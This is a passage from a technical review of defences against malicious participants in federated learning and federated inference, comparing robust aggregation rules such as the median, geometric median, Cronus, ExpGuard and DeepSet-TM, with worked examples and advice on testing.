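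FLCert extended the method in 2022 and added the separate groups described above. With 1,000 participants in 500 groups, it reached a certified accuracy of 81% on MNIST for 100 malicious participants, five times as many as in the earlier headline result. In another test, with moderately non-IID data, it reached at most 74%. Much of the gain comes from using smaller groups, because a group of two is much less likely to contain a malicious participant than a group of ten.

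That protection has several costs:

- Accuracy without an attack is lower than with one shared model, because each model learns from fewer participants. More groups tolerate more malicious participants but make this loss worse.
- The server has to store all *N* models and run every one of them for each answer.
- Very uneven data weaken the models. In the 2021 experiments, certified accuracy for ten malicious participants was 83% with highly non-IID data.
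- Small ensembles get less from random groups. With only 15 sampled groups among the 30 phone users, Cao and colleagues couldn't certify an answer against even one malicious participant. With 500 groups they could tolerate up to eight, at a much higher cost in training.

Separate groups need not mean more work for participants. A model for one group converged in fewer than 100 rounds, compared with roughly 1,000 for a single shared model. With the same amount of work per participant, certified accuracy was 73%, close to the maximum of 74%.

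Cao and colleagues also tested known attacks, not just the worst case. A single shared model generally did as well as FLCert or better when few participants were malicious, but FLCert did better when many were. Both resisted the attacks when trained with FLTrust, which requires trusted data. An operator who has such data may therefore gain little practical robustness from the extra models, although it still gains the proven worst-case guarantee.

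### Reputation and the patient attacker

A server can also judge participants by their record. *Defending Byzantine attacks in ensemble federated learning* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) proposes FLPhish, a scheme for ensembles whose participants have different models. It combines a "phishing" test, which uses examples whose answers the server already knows and is meant to expose Byzantine behaviour, with a reputation for each participant based on Bayesian inference. Li and colleagues report that FLPhish outperformed other defences across different shares of attackers and degrees of data imbalance.

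Bayesian reputation can be as simple as counting. *OpenCLAW-Nexus* (2026) describes a system in which each check of a participant's update ends in a pass or a fail, and a Beta distribution accumulates the results. If the server starts with no opinion, the expected reputation is

(passes + 1)/(passes + fails + 2)

A participant with 98 passes and no fails has a reputation of 0.99. If it then starts to lie and fails every check, its reputation doesn't drop below 0.5 until the 99th failure, and a longer record of passes would delay the drop further.

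The usual remedy is to give old results less weight. If the server multiplies both counts by 0.9 before adding each new result, a long honest record is worth only ten passes, and the reputation drops below 0.5 after seven failures. But this also lets an attacker regain a good reputation just as quickly by behaving well again, and it makes a short run of mistakes more harmful to honest participants.

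A better rule makes trust slower to gain than to lose. In a simulation of 500 rounds, *Secure and Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning via Co-Utility* (2021) found that a participant that turned bad lost reputation quickly, while one that turned good gained it slowly. Newcomers started with a reputation of zero and could reach a high one by behaving well. This is fair to honest newcomers, but a patient attacker would build up a reputation the same way.

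The server can only react to lies that it detects. Suppose 5% of examples are bait and participants can't recognise them. A hospital that lies about one patient has a 95% chance of avoiding the bait, and after 13 lies it still has a 51% chance of having avoided it every time. A single failed check also proves little, because an honest hospital that is right 90% of the time fails one check in ten. If a hospital lies only about one rare disease, the server can't detect it unless the bait includes cases of that disease.

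The bait must also stay secret. *OpenCLAW-Nexus* uses a public benchmark, which for CIFAR-10 is 5,000 images set aside from the training data. This avoids trusting a server's private dataset, but public images can't serve as bait in an ensemble that shares predictions.

In federated inference, an attacker may need only one false prediction at the right moment, and its reputation will fall only afterward. A bad record should therefore reduce a participant's weight, but a good one should never raise it above the cap. Several colluders can still each earn the maximum weight by behaving well over time, so the operator has to set the cap on the assumption that every member of a coalition has an excellent record.

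## Replacing the weighted average with a robust rule

With averaging, two colluding hospitals were enough to make the first patient's diagnosis wrong. They submitted 0.05 each against honest predictions of 0.70, 0.65 and 0.60, and the combined probability fell to 0.41. The median, the middle value when the submissions are sorted, is 0.60, which gives the correct diagnosis. Submitting 0 instead of 0.05 would not help the colluders, because the median would still be 0.60.

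### The median and the trimmed mean

Unlike an average, the median always stays between the lowest and highest honest values as long as fewer than half the participants are dishonest.

The trimmed mean is a compromise between the two. The server discards the *f* highest and the *f* lowest values and averages the rest. With five hospitals and *f* = 2, only the middle value remains, so the result is the median. With *f* = 1, the server discards 0.70 and one of the two false values, and the other false value lowers the result to 0.433. The operator must therefore set *f* to at least the number of colluders it wants to withstand.

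Both rules can discard a specialist's correct prediction. For the second patient, whose rare disease only one hospital recognised, the submissions were 0.95 and four times 0.38. The median and the trimmed mean with *f* = 1 are both 0.38. The plain average of 0.494 was also wrong, but it was close enough to 0.5 that a minimum combined confidence of 0.55 would withhold it. The median reports no disease with a confidence of 0.62, which passes that check.

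Dhasade and colleagues measured this loss of accuracy with 17 honest participants on CIFAR-100. When the data were very uneven, the plain average classified 77.9% of images correctly, the trimmed mean 74.0% and the median 65.0%. When they were less uneven, the figures were 81.4%, 80.1% and 77.6%.

### Several classes and the geometric median

With more than two classes, the simplest approach is to take the median of each class's probabilities separately. Suppose three honest hospitals assess the faint chest scan, and two colluders put all their probability on clear lungs:

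| | Viral | Clear lungs | Bacterial | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest hospital 1 | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 1 |
| Honest hospital 2 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 1 |
| Honest hospital 3 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Each colluder | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Average | 0.300 | 0.580 | 0.120 | 1 |
| Median of each class | 0.400 | 0.350 | 0.150 | 0.900 |
| Geometric median | 0.425 | 0.370 | 0.205 | 1 |

With the average, a sick patient would be sent home. Viral pneumonia has the highest median, but the medians add up to only 0.90 because each one can come from a different hospital. Roux and colleagues reject the class-by-class median and trimmed mean for this reason. Dividing each median by 0.90 makes them add up to 1. The server has to do this if it trains a student model or applies a confidence threshold, but not if it needs only the top class, because rescaling doesn't change the order of the classes. Rescaling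 is impossible if three hospitals each put all their probability on a different class, because every median is then 0.

The geometric median avoids this by treating each submission as a single point. It is the vector *y* with the smallest total distance to all the submissions:

‖*y* − *p*₁‖ + ‖*y* − *p*₂‖ + … + ‖*y* − *p*ₙ‖

The geometric median minimises the sum of the distances to the submissions, whereas the ordinary average minimises the sum of the squared distances. A submission twice as far away therefore pulls the average twice as hard, but pulls the geometric median no harder. The geometric median is always a mixture of the submissions, so it is a valid probability vector. With two classes, it is the ordinary median of the submitted probabilities for either class.

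The geometric median has no simple formula, but a computer can find it by repeated approximation. In Roux and colleagues' tests, this took less than a second for a million photographs in 14 classes.

The colluders still have some influence. In the table, viral pneumonia leads clear lungs by 0.20 in the honest predictions, but by about 0.05 under the geometric median.

### Cronus: discarding submissions that lean the same way

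The geometric median keeps every submission, whereas *Cronus* (Chang, Shejwalkar and colleagues, 2019) proposes discarding suspicious ones and averaging the rest. The method relies on the observation that colluders who want to shift an average without standing out individually must all skew their submissions in the same direction, which increases the variation among submissions along that direction.

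For each public example, the server:

1. calculates the average submission;
2. finds the direction in which the submissions vary most, which is the leading eigenvector of their covariance matrix;
3. measures how far each submission lies from the average along that direction;
4. discards the furthest ones;
5. repeats the process with the remaining submissions, then averages what is left.

The theoretical version removes a random portion each time and stops once the variation is small. In practice, Chang and colleagues make two passes and remove half the assumed share of dishonest participants in each. With two colluders among five hospitals, each pass removes one hospital. For the first patient, the average is 0.41, and the two submissions of 0.05 are the furthest from it. The server removes one of them, recalculates the average as 0.50 and removes the other. The average is then 0.65, which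 is the mean of the three honest hospitals' predictions.

A milder lie works better against this filter. If both colluders submit 0.44, the average is 0.566, and the submission furthest from it is now the honest 0.70. The server removes that submission and then the honest 0.65. The remaining submissions, 0.60, 0.44 and 0.44, average 0.493, so the ensemble misses a disease it would have diagnosed correctly without the filter.

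In theory, the filter's error is at most a multiple of σ√ε, where σ measures the spread of honest submissions and ε is the dishonest share. Unlike the bound for a class-by-class median, this bound doesn't grow with the number of values in a submission. But it requires a number of participants proportional to (*d*/ε) ln *d* for *d* classes. For ten classes and a dishonest share of 45%, that expression is about 51 before multiplying by an unspecified constant, so a small ensemble can't rely on the bound.

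Chang and colleagues tested Cronus with almost as many malicious participants as honest ones, with 15 malicious and 16 honest on CIFAR-10, and 31 and 32 on SVHN. The table shows the average accuracy of the participants' models, in per cent. Purchase is a dataset of shopping records.

| Dataset | Training alone | Cronus, no attack | Cronus, strongest attack tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 87.5 | 91.1 | 89.8 |
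| MNIST | 92.8 | 95.2 | 93.7 |
| Purchase | 76.3 | 89.6 | 88.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 66.8 | 80.1 | 78.0 |

The losses are small, but the strongest attacks were label flipping and "Little is Enough", which other researchers had designed for shared data or parameters. The comparison was with robust rules applied to shared parameters, so part of the advantage may come from sharing predictions, which already limits attackers under a plain average.

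### Weights from clusters

Yu and colleagues keep the weighted average and let the server derive the weights from the submissions. For each class, the server:

1. averages each participant's logits over the public examples of that class;
2. groups the participants' averages with spectral clustering, which puts similar vectors together;
3. assumes that the largest group is honest and averages it to get a reference vector;
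4. calculates the cosine similarity between each participant's average and the reference;
5. turns the similarities into weights with a softmax that includes a temperature.

Each participant's final weight is the average of its weights across all classes. Yu and colleagues report that the method resisted several poisoning attacks on MNIST.

The third step depends on honest participants forming the largest group. Suppose 9 of 20 participants collude and send nearly identical vectors. If the 11 honest participants split into groups of 6 and 5 because their data differ, the colluders form the largest group, and the server measures everyone else against them.

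Cosine similarity compares directions and ignores length, which is a weakness when the server averages raw logits. Suppose one of five participants has a similarity of −0.5 to the reference and the others have a similarity of 1. At a temperature of 1, that participant's weight falls from 0.20 to 0.053. The participant can recover the lost influence by multiplying its logits by about four, which leaves its similarity unchanged. Applying softmax to each submission before averaging prevents this. Averaging over a whole class also hides a participant that lies about only a few patients.

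### ExpGuard: remembering who stood out

Roux and colleagues designed ExpGuard to use evidence from all the public examples and from earlier rounds. In each round, the server gives every participant an outlier score σᵢ and updates its weight:

new weight = old weight × e^(−σᵢ)

The server then rescales the weights to sum to 1 and takes the weighted average. The score can be the participant's distance from a robust estimate such as the geometric median. The version that worked best, ExpGuard with filtering, uses the distance along Cronus's direction of greatest variation, but the server doesn't discard any participants.

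Suppose 11 honest participants score 0.2 in every round and 9 dishonest ones score 1.0. The dishonest participants' share of the weight falls from 45% to 27% in the first round and to 7% by the third. A long honest record doesn't slow this decline, as it would if reputation were based on counting passes and fails. A patient attacker can still gain weight by staying closer to the consensus than honest participants do. An attacker who scored 0.1 in every round would have 2.7 times the weight of an honest participant after ten rounds, so a weight cap remains useful.

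The scale of the score matters too. If the server sums the distances over the 90,000 public images used for CINIC-10, a difference of 0.001 per image becomes a difference of 90. Since e^(−90) is practically zero, the participant closest to the consensus would get nearly all the weight. Averaging the distances over the images avoids this.

The table shows the server model's accuracy (%) on CINIC-10 when 9 of the 20 participants were dishonest. Without an attack, accuracy was 80.2%.

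| Attack | Geometric median | Cronus | ExpGuard with filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same random label | 79.3 | 76.6 | 78.8 |
| Loss maximisation (LMA) | 75.0 | 71.1 | 77.4 |
| Class prior (CPA) | 71.2 | 65.9 | 79.2 |

CPA reduced the plain average to 45.9%, but ExpGuard with filtering lost only one point. The geometric median's 71.2% has a standard deviation of 5.2 points over two runs, so the exact gap between it and Cronus is uncertain. On Clothing1M, a set of clothing photographs, the two methods switched order under LMA, with Cronus at 61.4% and the geometric median at 58.3%.

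Cronus and ExpGuard with filtering examine the same direction, so the difference between them probably comes from how much evidence they combine. If 45% of the participants send a false vector and 55% send an honest one, the average lies 0.45 of the way from the honest vector to the false one. The dishonest participants are then only slightly further from the average than the honest ones, at 0.55 of the gap against 0.45. Ordinary disagreement can easily hide that difference on a single image, causing Cronus to discard the wrong participants, but the difference becomes clear over thousands of images.

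Roux and colleagues claim that ExpGuard substantially improves every rule it is combined with, but their CINIC-10 results don't support this. Under CPA, adding ExpGuard to the plain average left accuracy at 45.8%, and adding it to the geometric median raised accuracy from 71.2% to 71.9%. Under LMA, ExpGuard made the geometric median slightly worse.

Chang and colleagues had already found that measuring distance from a plain average is dangerous. In their attack on shared parameters, one participant sends a vector so extreme that it moves the average far away, and a second sends a vector close to the new average. The second then looks like the most reliable participant and gets almost all the weight. On SVHN, the attack reduced accuracy from 93.9% to 0.9%. Probabilities can't move an average that far, but dishonest participants with 45% of the weight can still distort it.

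### Attacks disguised as honest predictions

ExpGuard succeeds against LMA and CPA partly because neither attack is designed to avoid detection. Roux and colleagues therefore built disguised versions, in which dishonest participants may send only mixtures of the honest predictions, so that every false submission stays within the honest range. The most harmful mixture is always a single honest prediction, so the colluders all copy whichever wrong or uncertain honest prediction does the most harm.

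If every honest hospital is on the right side of 0.5, colluders who copy an honest prediction can't change a two-class diagnosis. But suppose three honest hospitals submit 0.75, 0.62 and 0.45 for a patient with the disease, and two colluders copy the 0.45. The average is 0.544, which still gives the correct diagnosis, but the median is 0.45, so an ensemble that uses the median misses the disease. Cronus's filter also fails, because it discards 0.75 and 0.62 as outliers.

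The next table shows how the disguise affected ExpGuard with filtering, again with 9 of 20 participants dishonest. Without an attack, accuracy on CIFAR-100 was 66.8%.

| Attack | CINIC-10: open → disguised | CIFAR-100: open → disguised |
|---|---|---|
| LMA | 77.4 → 73.3 | 57.2 → 49.3 |
| CPA | 79.2 → 72.9 | 62.1 → 46.4 |

The plain average handled the disguised attacks slightly better than ExpGuard with filtering did. The disguise makes each false submission milder, so it distorts the average less, and the plain average has no detection step for the disguise to evade.

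The plain average still isn't the better choice overall, because the server can't know which attack to expect. Roux and colleagues therefore recommend the defence that loses the least accuracy under its worst-case attack. On CINIC-10, the lowest accuracy in these tests was 72.9% for ExpGuard with filtering and 45.9% for the plain average. The advantage is less certain on CIFAR-100, where ExpGuard fell to 46.4% and the plain average to 41.8% under open LMA.

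All these tests assume that the participants' private data and the public dataset come from the same distribution. Roux and colleagues avoided non-IID data because it causes serious problems even without an attack. They also point out that it makes malicious contributions harder to distinguish from unusual but valuable ones. ExpGuard would treat a specialist hospital as an outlier in every round. If the specialist scored 0.4 and the others scored 0.2, it would have about an eighth of their weight after ten rounds.

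The CIFAR-100 results are also limited because Roux and colleagues found no suitable public dataset and used the same images as private and public data, which they acknowledge is unrealistic.

### When attackers can change with every query

ExpGuard needs persistent participant identities and many examples on which to judge the participants. A server that answers single queries may have neither. Dhasade and colleagues study this case, allowing up to *f* of the *n* participants to send any valid probability vector for each query, where *f* is less than half of *n*.

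A robust average is certain to give the same answer as the average of everyone's honest predictions only if the top class's lead is large compared with the disagreement between the models. With a small lead, the two averages can be almost identical, such as 0.501 and 0.499, and still lead to different diagnoses.

For each class, let the variance be the average squared difference between the participants' honest probabilities and their mean. Call the square root of the largest variance σ. The trimmed mean is certain to preserve the answer if the top class leads by more than

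2(√(κ*n*/(*n* − *f*)) + √(*f*/(*n* − *f*))) σ

where κ = (6*f*/(*n* − 2*f*)) × (1 + *f*/(*n* − 2*f*)). The part in front of σ depends only on the number of participants:

| Participants | Dishonest | Lead needed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 4.7σ |
| 5 | 2 | 17.1σ |
| 17 | 1 | 1.8σ |
| 17 | 4 | 5.6σ |
| 100 | 10 | 2.6σ |

Suppose the fifth hospital's real prediction for the first patient is 0.65. The average of all five honest predictions is then 0.644, the lead is 0.288 and σ is about 0.034. The condition requires a lead of 0.16 to withstand one dishonest hospital and 0.58 to withstand two, so it certifies the diagnosis against one dishonest hospital but not two.

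The diagnosis is actually safe against any two lying hospitals. All five honest predictions are above 0.5, so three correct predictions would remain and keep the median above 0.5. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and it is very conservative in small ensembles.

A server also can't check the condition for a live query, because it sees the submissions only after any corruption. It can estimate how often the condition holds by collecting honest predictions on test examples. The certificate guarantees only agreement with the honest average, which was wrong for the second patient.

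### A learned combiner

Dhasade and colleagues also train a neural network to combine the predictions. Their method, DeepSet-TM, has three parts:

1. A small network turns each submission into a list of numbers.
2. The server combines these lists into one with a trimmed mean.
3. A second small network turns the combined list into a prediction.

The order of the submissions makes no difference, so the server has to consider only which participants might lie. Training therefore takes much less computation. With 17 participants and up to four liars, there are 3,213 possible groups of liars.

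The server trains the networks on labelled examples using adversarial training, which exposes them to simulated attacks. For each example, it replaces the submissions of a random group of participants with random probabilities, then adjusts these in 50 small steps to make the networks' prediction as wrong as possible. After trying 300 groups, it updates the networks to answer correctly despite the worst attack found. The middle part uses a plain average during training and the trimmed mean only when the server answers queries, because trimming during training would require more computation.

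The main tests used 17 participants, four of them dishonest, with moderately uneven data. Dhasade and colleagues compared DeepSet-TM with the plain average, the median, the trimmed mean and the geometric median under six attacks. Two of the attacks were versions of one they designed, which puts all the false probability on the second most likely class. One version picks that class from each attacker's own prediction, and the other picks it from the combined prediction before the attack. The strongest of the six was a gradient attack, which adjusts the false submissions step by step against the server's rule. The table gives the lowest accuracy under any attack, in per cent. AG-News is a set of news articles.

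| Dataset | Best of the four fixed rules, all six attacks | DeepSet-TM, all six attacks | Best of the four fixed rules, without the gradient attack | DeepSet-TM, without the gradient attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 27.8 | 48.2 | 49.3 | 51.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | 44.9 | 49.6 | 62.3 | 63.7 |
| AG-News | 55.3 | 77.5 | 74.1 | 77.5 |

Dhasade and colleagues' headline gain of 4.7 to 22.2 points comes from the first two results columns. DeepSet-TM was trained against the same kind of gradient attack used in this comparison, and they exclude that attack from another comparison as unfair. Excluding it here reduces the gain to between 1.4 and 3.4 points.

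The gradient attack's results are also puzzling for the plain average. The most harmful attack on a plain average puts all the false probability on the class that the honest predictions rank second, and the researchers' own attack nearly does this when it uses the combined prediction. Yet that version left the plain average's accuracy at 42.7% on CIFAR-10, while the gradient attack reduced it to 24.6%.

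Trimming and adversarial training each improved the network's worst result without the gradient attack, and using both improved it further. On CIFAR-100 with very uneven data, that result was 30.8% with neither, 55.0% with trimming alone, 54.1% with adversarial training alone and 56.7% with both. On CIFAR-10, the corresponding figures were 32.1%, 35.5%, 35.7% and 43.0%. An operator who already has a learned combiner could add trimming first, since it needs no retraining.

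DeepSet-TM isn't the best choice against every attack. On CIFAR-10 with very uneven data, it reached 46.6% accuracy under LMA, while the geometric median reached 55.6%. Without an attack, it reached 66.2% on the same data, about 5 points less than two other learned methods that are much easier to attack. Unlike the trimmed mean, it has no certificate. The server also needs labelled data, for which Dhasade and colleagues set aside 10% of the training examples, and must assume a maximum number of malicious clients in advance.

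The networks' inputs don't identify who sent each submission, so the networks can't learn that a particular hospital is the specialist for a disease. They can only learn to recognise combinations of predictions in which a lone dissenter tends to be right, and an attacker could try to imitate such a combination.

### When to replace the safeguards and when to add to them

A robust rule replaces only the server's averaging step. The server still has to check the format beforehand and decide afterward whether to answer.

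The weight cap is unnecessary if all participants count equally and each is a separate organisation, but it is still essential if the robust rule uses unequal weights. In the earlier example with a cap of 0.08, seven colluders among 20 participants held 56% of the weight, enough to decide any weighted median.

A shared temperature does less harm under a median than under an average. With two classes, it keeps the submissions in the same order. When one hospital is dishonest, softening at *T* = 2 therefore lowers the first patient's median only from 0.62 to 0.561, and the diagnosis stays correct. The same temperature caused a wrong diagnosis under the average. Limits on extreme probabilities also matter less, because the median ignores how extreme an outlier is. A filter should use the original submissions, since a limit makes false ones look more ordinary.

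Replacing the capped average makes sense when participants have similar data and the main threat is collusion among several participants, but fewer than half. For distillation where participants keep stable identities, ExpGuard with filtering has the best published results, and a cap should limit the weight it can give any participant. For single queries, the geometric median is a reasonable default. DeepSet-TM is worth considering if the server has plenty of labelled examples and can retrain the combiner when participants change their models.

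If participants specialise, it is safer to keep the capped average and calculate the median alongside it. The server then answers only if both favour the same class and the average reaches the combined minimum, here 0.55:

| Case | Average | Median | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious disease, one dishonest hospital | 0.792 | 0.97 | correct answer issued |
| First patient, one dishonest hospital | 0.516 | 0.62 | withheld |
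| First patient, two colluders | 0.41 | 0.60 | withheld |
| Rare disease, one specialist, no attack | 0.494 | 0.38 | withheld |
| Two colluders copying an honest 0.45 | 0.544 | 0.45 | withheld |

This prevents every wrong answer in the table, but a doctor has to review four of the five cases, and colluders can create more of these disagreements. It also fails when an honest mistake helps the colluders. If the honest hospitals submit 0.70, 0.65 and 0.45 and the two colluders each submit 0.05, the average is 0.38 and the median is 0.45. Both rules then give the same wrong diagnosis, and the server issues it.

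## Testing a defence before relying on it

A rule that issued an answer only when the average and the median agreed prevented every wrong diagnosis in a table of five cases, but failed on a sixth. Hand-picked cases can show how a rule fails, but to estimate how often it fails, the operator needs to simulate dishonest participants and test the rule on many examples with known answers.

### A test plan

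Testing federated inference is cheap because nobody has to retrain a model. The operator collects each participant's submissions for the labelled examples once and saves them. It can then replace some of them with false ones, rerun the server's calculation and repeat this thousands of times. The plan has six steps:

1. Divide the labelled examples in two. Use one half to fit temperatures and thresholds, and keep the other half for testing.
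2. Measure the plain average with equal weights and no attack. This is the baseline. Also measure the average with the server's intended weights, because a cap has no effect on equal ones.
3. Switch on the cap, the temperature and the threshold one at a time, then all together. Three safeguards have only eight on-off combinations, so the operator can test them all.
4. Add dishonest participants, from one to just under half. With 20 participants, the operator could test 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9.
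5. Repeat the test with similar and with non-IID data.
6. In each setting, run fixed attacks first, then attacks adapted to the defence.

The plan assumes that the saved submissions are honest. If a participant is already lying, the baseline will be too low.

The result also depends on which participants are dishonest. There are 167,960 ways to choose 9 participants out of 20, so the operator has to test a sample of them. The sample should include the nine participants with the most weight and some groups containing the only specialist in a disease.

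For step 5, an operator can train stand-in models on a public dataset, divided evenly in one test and unevenly in another, because it can't make its hospitals' data more alike. Results on similar data may not carry over to non-IID data, which differ between participants. In *ProDiGy* (2025), with three of ten participants malicious, two changes to training made defences more robust on similar data, but neither helped consistently on non-IID data. *Enabling Trustworthy Federated Learning via Remote Attestation for Mitigating Byzantine Threats* (2025) reports that defences on non-IID data misclassified legitimate updates as malicious, which lowered accuracy.

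Distillation takes longer to test because each setting requires training a new student. The operator will have to test fewer settings, but should still use several random seeds for each.

### Adapting the attack to the defence

The fixed attacks can include label flipping, the class prior attack and a submission with all its probability on the honest runner-up. For the adapted attacks, the operator should assume that the attacker knows every setting:

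| Known setting | Adapted attack |
|---|---|
| Weight cap | Exaggerate reports until every colluder reaches the cap |
| Temperature | Send probabilities of 0 and 1, or multiply the logits by *T* in advance |
| Limit on a submission's confidence | Submit the most extreme value that the server accepts |
| Minimum combined confidence | Push correct answers just below it, or false ones just above it |
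| Outlier filter or robust rule | Copy the honest prediction that does the most harm |

With two classes, the operator can find the most harmful false value by trying every probability from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01. This search would have shown that two colluders can defeat Cronus's filter with 0.44 but not with 0.05.

"Accuracy under the worst attack" can mean the lowest accuracy under any single attack, or the accuracy when the attacker picks the most effective attack for each example. Suppose the ensemble answers 900 of 1,000 examples correctly without an attack. One attack spoils 80 of those answers and another spoils 60, with 20 in common. Accuracy is 82% by the first measure and 78% by the second, because the two attacks together spoil 120 different answers. Dhasade and colleagues use the second, stricter measure in their definition of robustness, where an answer counts as correct only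 if no permitted false submission can change it. In their experiments, they report the lowest accuracy under a single attack. The operator should use the stricter measure for federated inference, because an attacker can change its method with every query.

### What to measure

| Measure | How to calculate it |
|---|---|
| Accuracy lost without attack | The plain average's accuracy minus the defence's, with everyone honest |
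| Accuracy under the worst attack | The share of examples that the ensemble still answers correctly |
| Recall for the targeted class | The share of real cases of that class that the ensemble identifies |
| Calibration error | The average gap between confidence and accuracy, with and without an attack |
| Answers withheld | The share of examples without an automatic answer, in total and for each class |
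| Weight held by dishonest participants | Their total aggregation weight after all capping and filtering |
| Honest participants wrongly excluded | The number that the server removes or leaves with almost no weight |

Withheld answers can make accuracy look better than it is. Suppose the server answers 700 of 1,000 examples correctly, answers 20 wrongly and withholds 280. Its accuracy is 97% on the examples it answers but only 70% on all examples. The operator should report all three counts.

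### How overall accuracy hides a rare disease

Suppose 20 of 1,000 test patients have a rare disease, and the ensemble decides whether each patient has it. The numbers are invented:

| Situation | Correct among 980 without the disease | Found among 20 with it | Overall accuracy | Recall | Mean accuracy of the two groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 941 | 16 | 95.7% | 80% | 88% |
| Attack on all patients | 911 | 15 | 92.6% | 75% | 84% |
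| Attack on the rare disease | 941 | 2 | 94.3% | 10% | 53% |
| Server never reports the disease | 980 | 0 | 98.0% | 0% | 50% |

The attack on the rare disease is milder than the other attack by overall accuracy, and a server that never reports the disease has the highest accuracy. Yet the attack hides 14 of the 16 cases that the ensemble would have found.

Twenty cases are also too few for a precise result. If 16 of them are found, the true recall could plausibly be between about 58% and 92%. Finding 160 out of 200 narrows the range to between 74% and 85%. The operator should therefore collect extra cases of any disease whose recall it wants to protect, even if this makes the test set less typical of its patients.

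### Common faults in published tests

Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding FL Defenses*, examined how 50 papers had tested their defences. Three of the five researchers also wrote *HYDRA-FL*. They found six common faults and repeated some of the tests without them, mostly with 20% of participants malicious:

| Fault | How common | What a different test showed |
|---|---|---|
| Easy data | About 30% relied on MNIST | A trimmed mean lost less than 1 point on MNIST but up to 50 on CIFAR-10 |
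| Similar data for all participants | About 50% | Under the same attack, a trimmed mean reached 80% on moderately uneven clothing pictures and 59% on very uneven ones |
| Slow training | About 40% | An attack cut accuracy on MNIST from 96% to 81% over 2,000 rounds, but only from 98% to 96% with a faster method that needed 50 |
| Only small systems | Only 24% tested systems with very many devices | With about 300,000 users, an attack had no effect on plain averaging when under 2% were malicious |
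| Simple attacks | About 40% | An adapted attack defeated a detector that had made no mistakes in simpler tests |
| Only overall accuracy | Only 4% measured participants separately | Rare classes suffered much more than the overall figure suggested |

FLDetector predicts each participant's next update from earlier ones and removes participants whose updates don't match. In Khan and colleagues' attack, malicious participants send roughly the predicted update plus a small harmful change. In one MNIST test, the detector missed all the malicious participants and removed 45% of the honest ones. With 20 malicious participants out of 100, that leaves 44 honest ones, so the malicious share rises from 20% to 31%. A test that counted only the attackers caught would have missed the removal of honest participants.

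For the last fault, Khan and colleagues removed 90% of the images from nine of CIFAR-10's ten classes. An attack then lowered overall accuracy from 68% to 48%. Accuracy on the full-sized class fell from 86.2% to 64.3%, while average accuracy on the other nine roughly halved, from about 48% to 23%.

A much larger comparison gives another reason not to trust a single test. In *SoK*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran 15 attacks against 17 defences on two datasets, with two training methods and both IID and non-IID data, for a total of 2,040 settings. On MNIST, plain averaging had an average accuracy of 62.4% under attacks on the parameters. Six defences did worse, including the trimmed mean (59.1%) and a version of the geometric median (59.5%). On CIFAR-10, both of these beat plain averaging, so an operator's conclusion about either defence could depend on which dataset they tested.

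The type of data mattered even more for some defences. In one group of MNIST tests, the median's average accuracy fell from 91.9% with similar data to 52.3% with non-IID data. FLTrust, which uses trusted data, fell only from 95.4% to 88.3%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that almost no existing defence is robust on non-IID data. All these figures are averages over several attacks, so a defence can score fairly well and still fail completely against one.

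The tests of poisoned training data, most of which used backdoors, show why a targeted attack's success should be measured separately from overall accuracy. With plain averaging, accuracy on MNIST averaged 89.6%, but the attacks succeeded on 76.7% of the inputs they targeted.

Both studies mainly cover systems that share parameters, so an operator can't use their accuracy figures to choose a rule for combining predictions. Slow training doesn't matter in federated inference, although more rounds of distillation give an attacker more opportunities. The other faults can occur in any test of a federated ensemble.

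### When a robust rule is worse than none

Mohammadi Ruzbahani, Yazdinejad and Karimipour (2026), in *FedReason*, tested a server that asks a large language model to inspect the participants' parameters and write a program for combining them. They compared it with fixed rules on moderately non-IID CIFAR-10 data, with three of ten participants malicious. One of the rules, Krum, keeps only the update closest to its neighbours. The table shows accuracy and the attackers' share of the weight, both in per cent:

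| Rule | No attack | Flipped labels | Reversed updates | Attackers' weight with flipped labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 87.34 | 78.93 | 10.00 | 29.1 |
| Median | 84.94 | 71.19 | 57.17 | 26.7 |
| Trimmed mean | 86.07 | 71.94 | 51.44 | 27.0 |
| Krum | 52.95 | 52.70 | 51.82 | 0.8 |
| FLTrust | 87.81 | 86.20 | 85.95 | 2.4 |
| FedReason | 87.77 | 84.94 | 85.24 | 4.3 |

With flipped labels, plain averaging beat the median and the trimmed mean by at least 7 points and Krum by 26. The attack tests used only two random seeds, but the reported spread implies that plain averaging scored about 75% with one and 83% with the other, ahead of all three rules both times. The median and the trimmed mean hardly reduced the attackers' weight. They probably also discarded useful parts of honest updates, since such rules assume that honest participants resemble one another.

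Krum's results show why the operator needs several measures to judge a defence. Krum had the lowest accuracy of any rule in the table, because it used only one of the ten participants even when all were honest. Yet it ranked best on the weight given to attackers, which was almost zero, and on the accuracy lost to the attack, which was only 0.25 points.

The ranking changed completely when each attacker reversed its update and tripled its size. Plain averaging then did no better than guessing. An attacker can't send an oversized probability vector, so this result is no reason to reject a plain average of predictions. Flipped labels threaten both systems that average updates and systems that average predictions, although the damage may differ. Mohammadi Ruzbahani and colleagues didn't test attackers that adapt to FedReason, so its good results don't show how well it would withstand them.

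### When the test is too easy

Muallem, Kausar and colleagues (2026), in *BRFID*, tested an ensemble that detects attacks in network traffic. Each of three participants trained 100 decision trees, and the server took a majority vote of all 300. One participant flipped up to 60% of its training labels:

| Labels flipped | Ensemble's accuracy | Dishonest participant's own accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99.96% | 99.96% |
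| 20% | 99.94% | 99.82% |
| 40% | 99.94% | 97.65% |
| 60% | 99.96% | 84.33% |

The ensemble was bound to look strong because, even if all 100 poisoned trees voted for the same wrong answer, they would need more than 50 of the 200 honest trees to vote with them. That would almost never happen, since both honest participants' models were right at least 99.9% of the time before the attack. The researchers could have made the test harder by using examples on which the honest trees disagreed and an attacker that chose its targets. They couldn't have added a second dishonest participant without giving dishonest participants a majority of the three.

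Muallem and colleagues also suggest treating a drop in the dishonest participant's accuracy as a warning sign. Like other checks on labelled examples, this can miss selective lying. With 20% of labels flipped, accuracy fell by just 0.14 points. The 84.33% accuracy is puzzling, because a model that learns from mostly reversed labels should usually be wrong. The results come from a single run, as Muallem and colleagues acknowledge.

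### Deciding that a defence has failed

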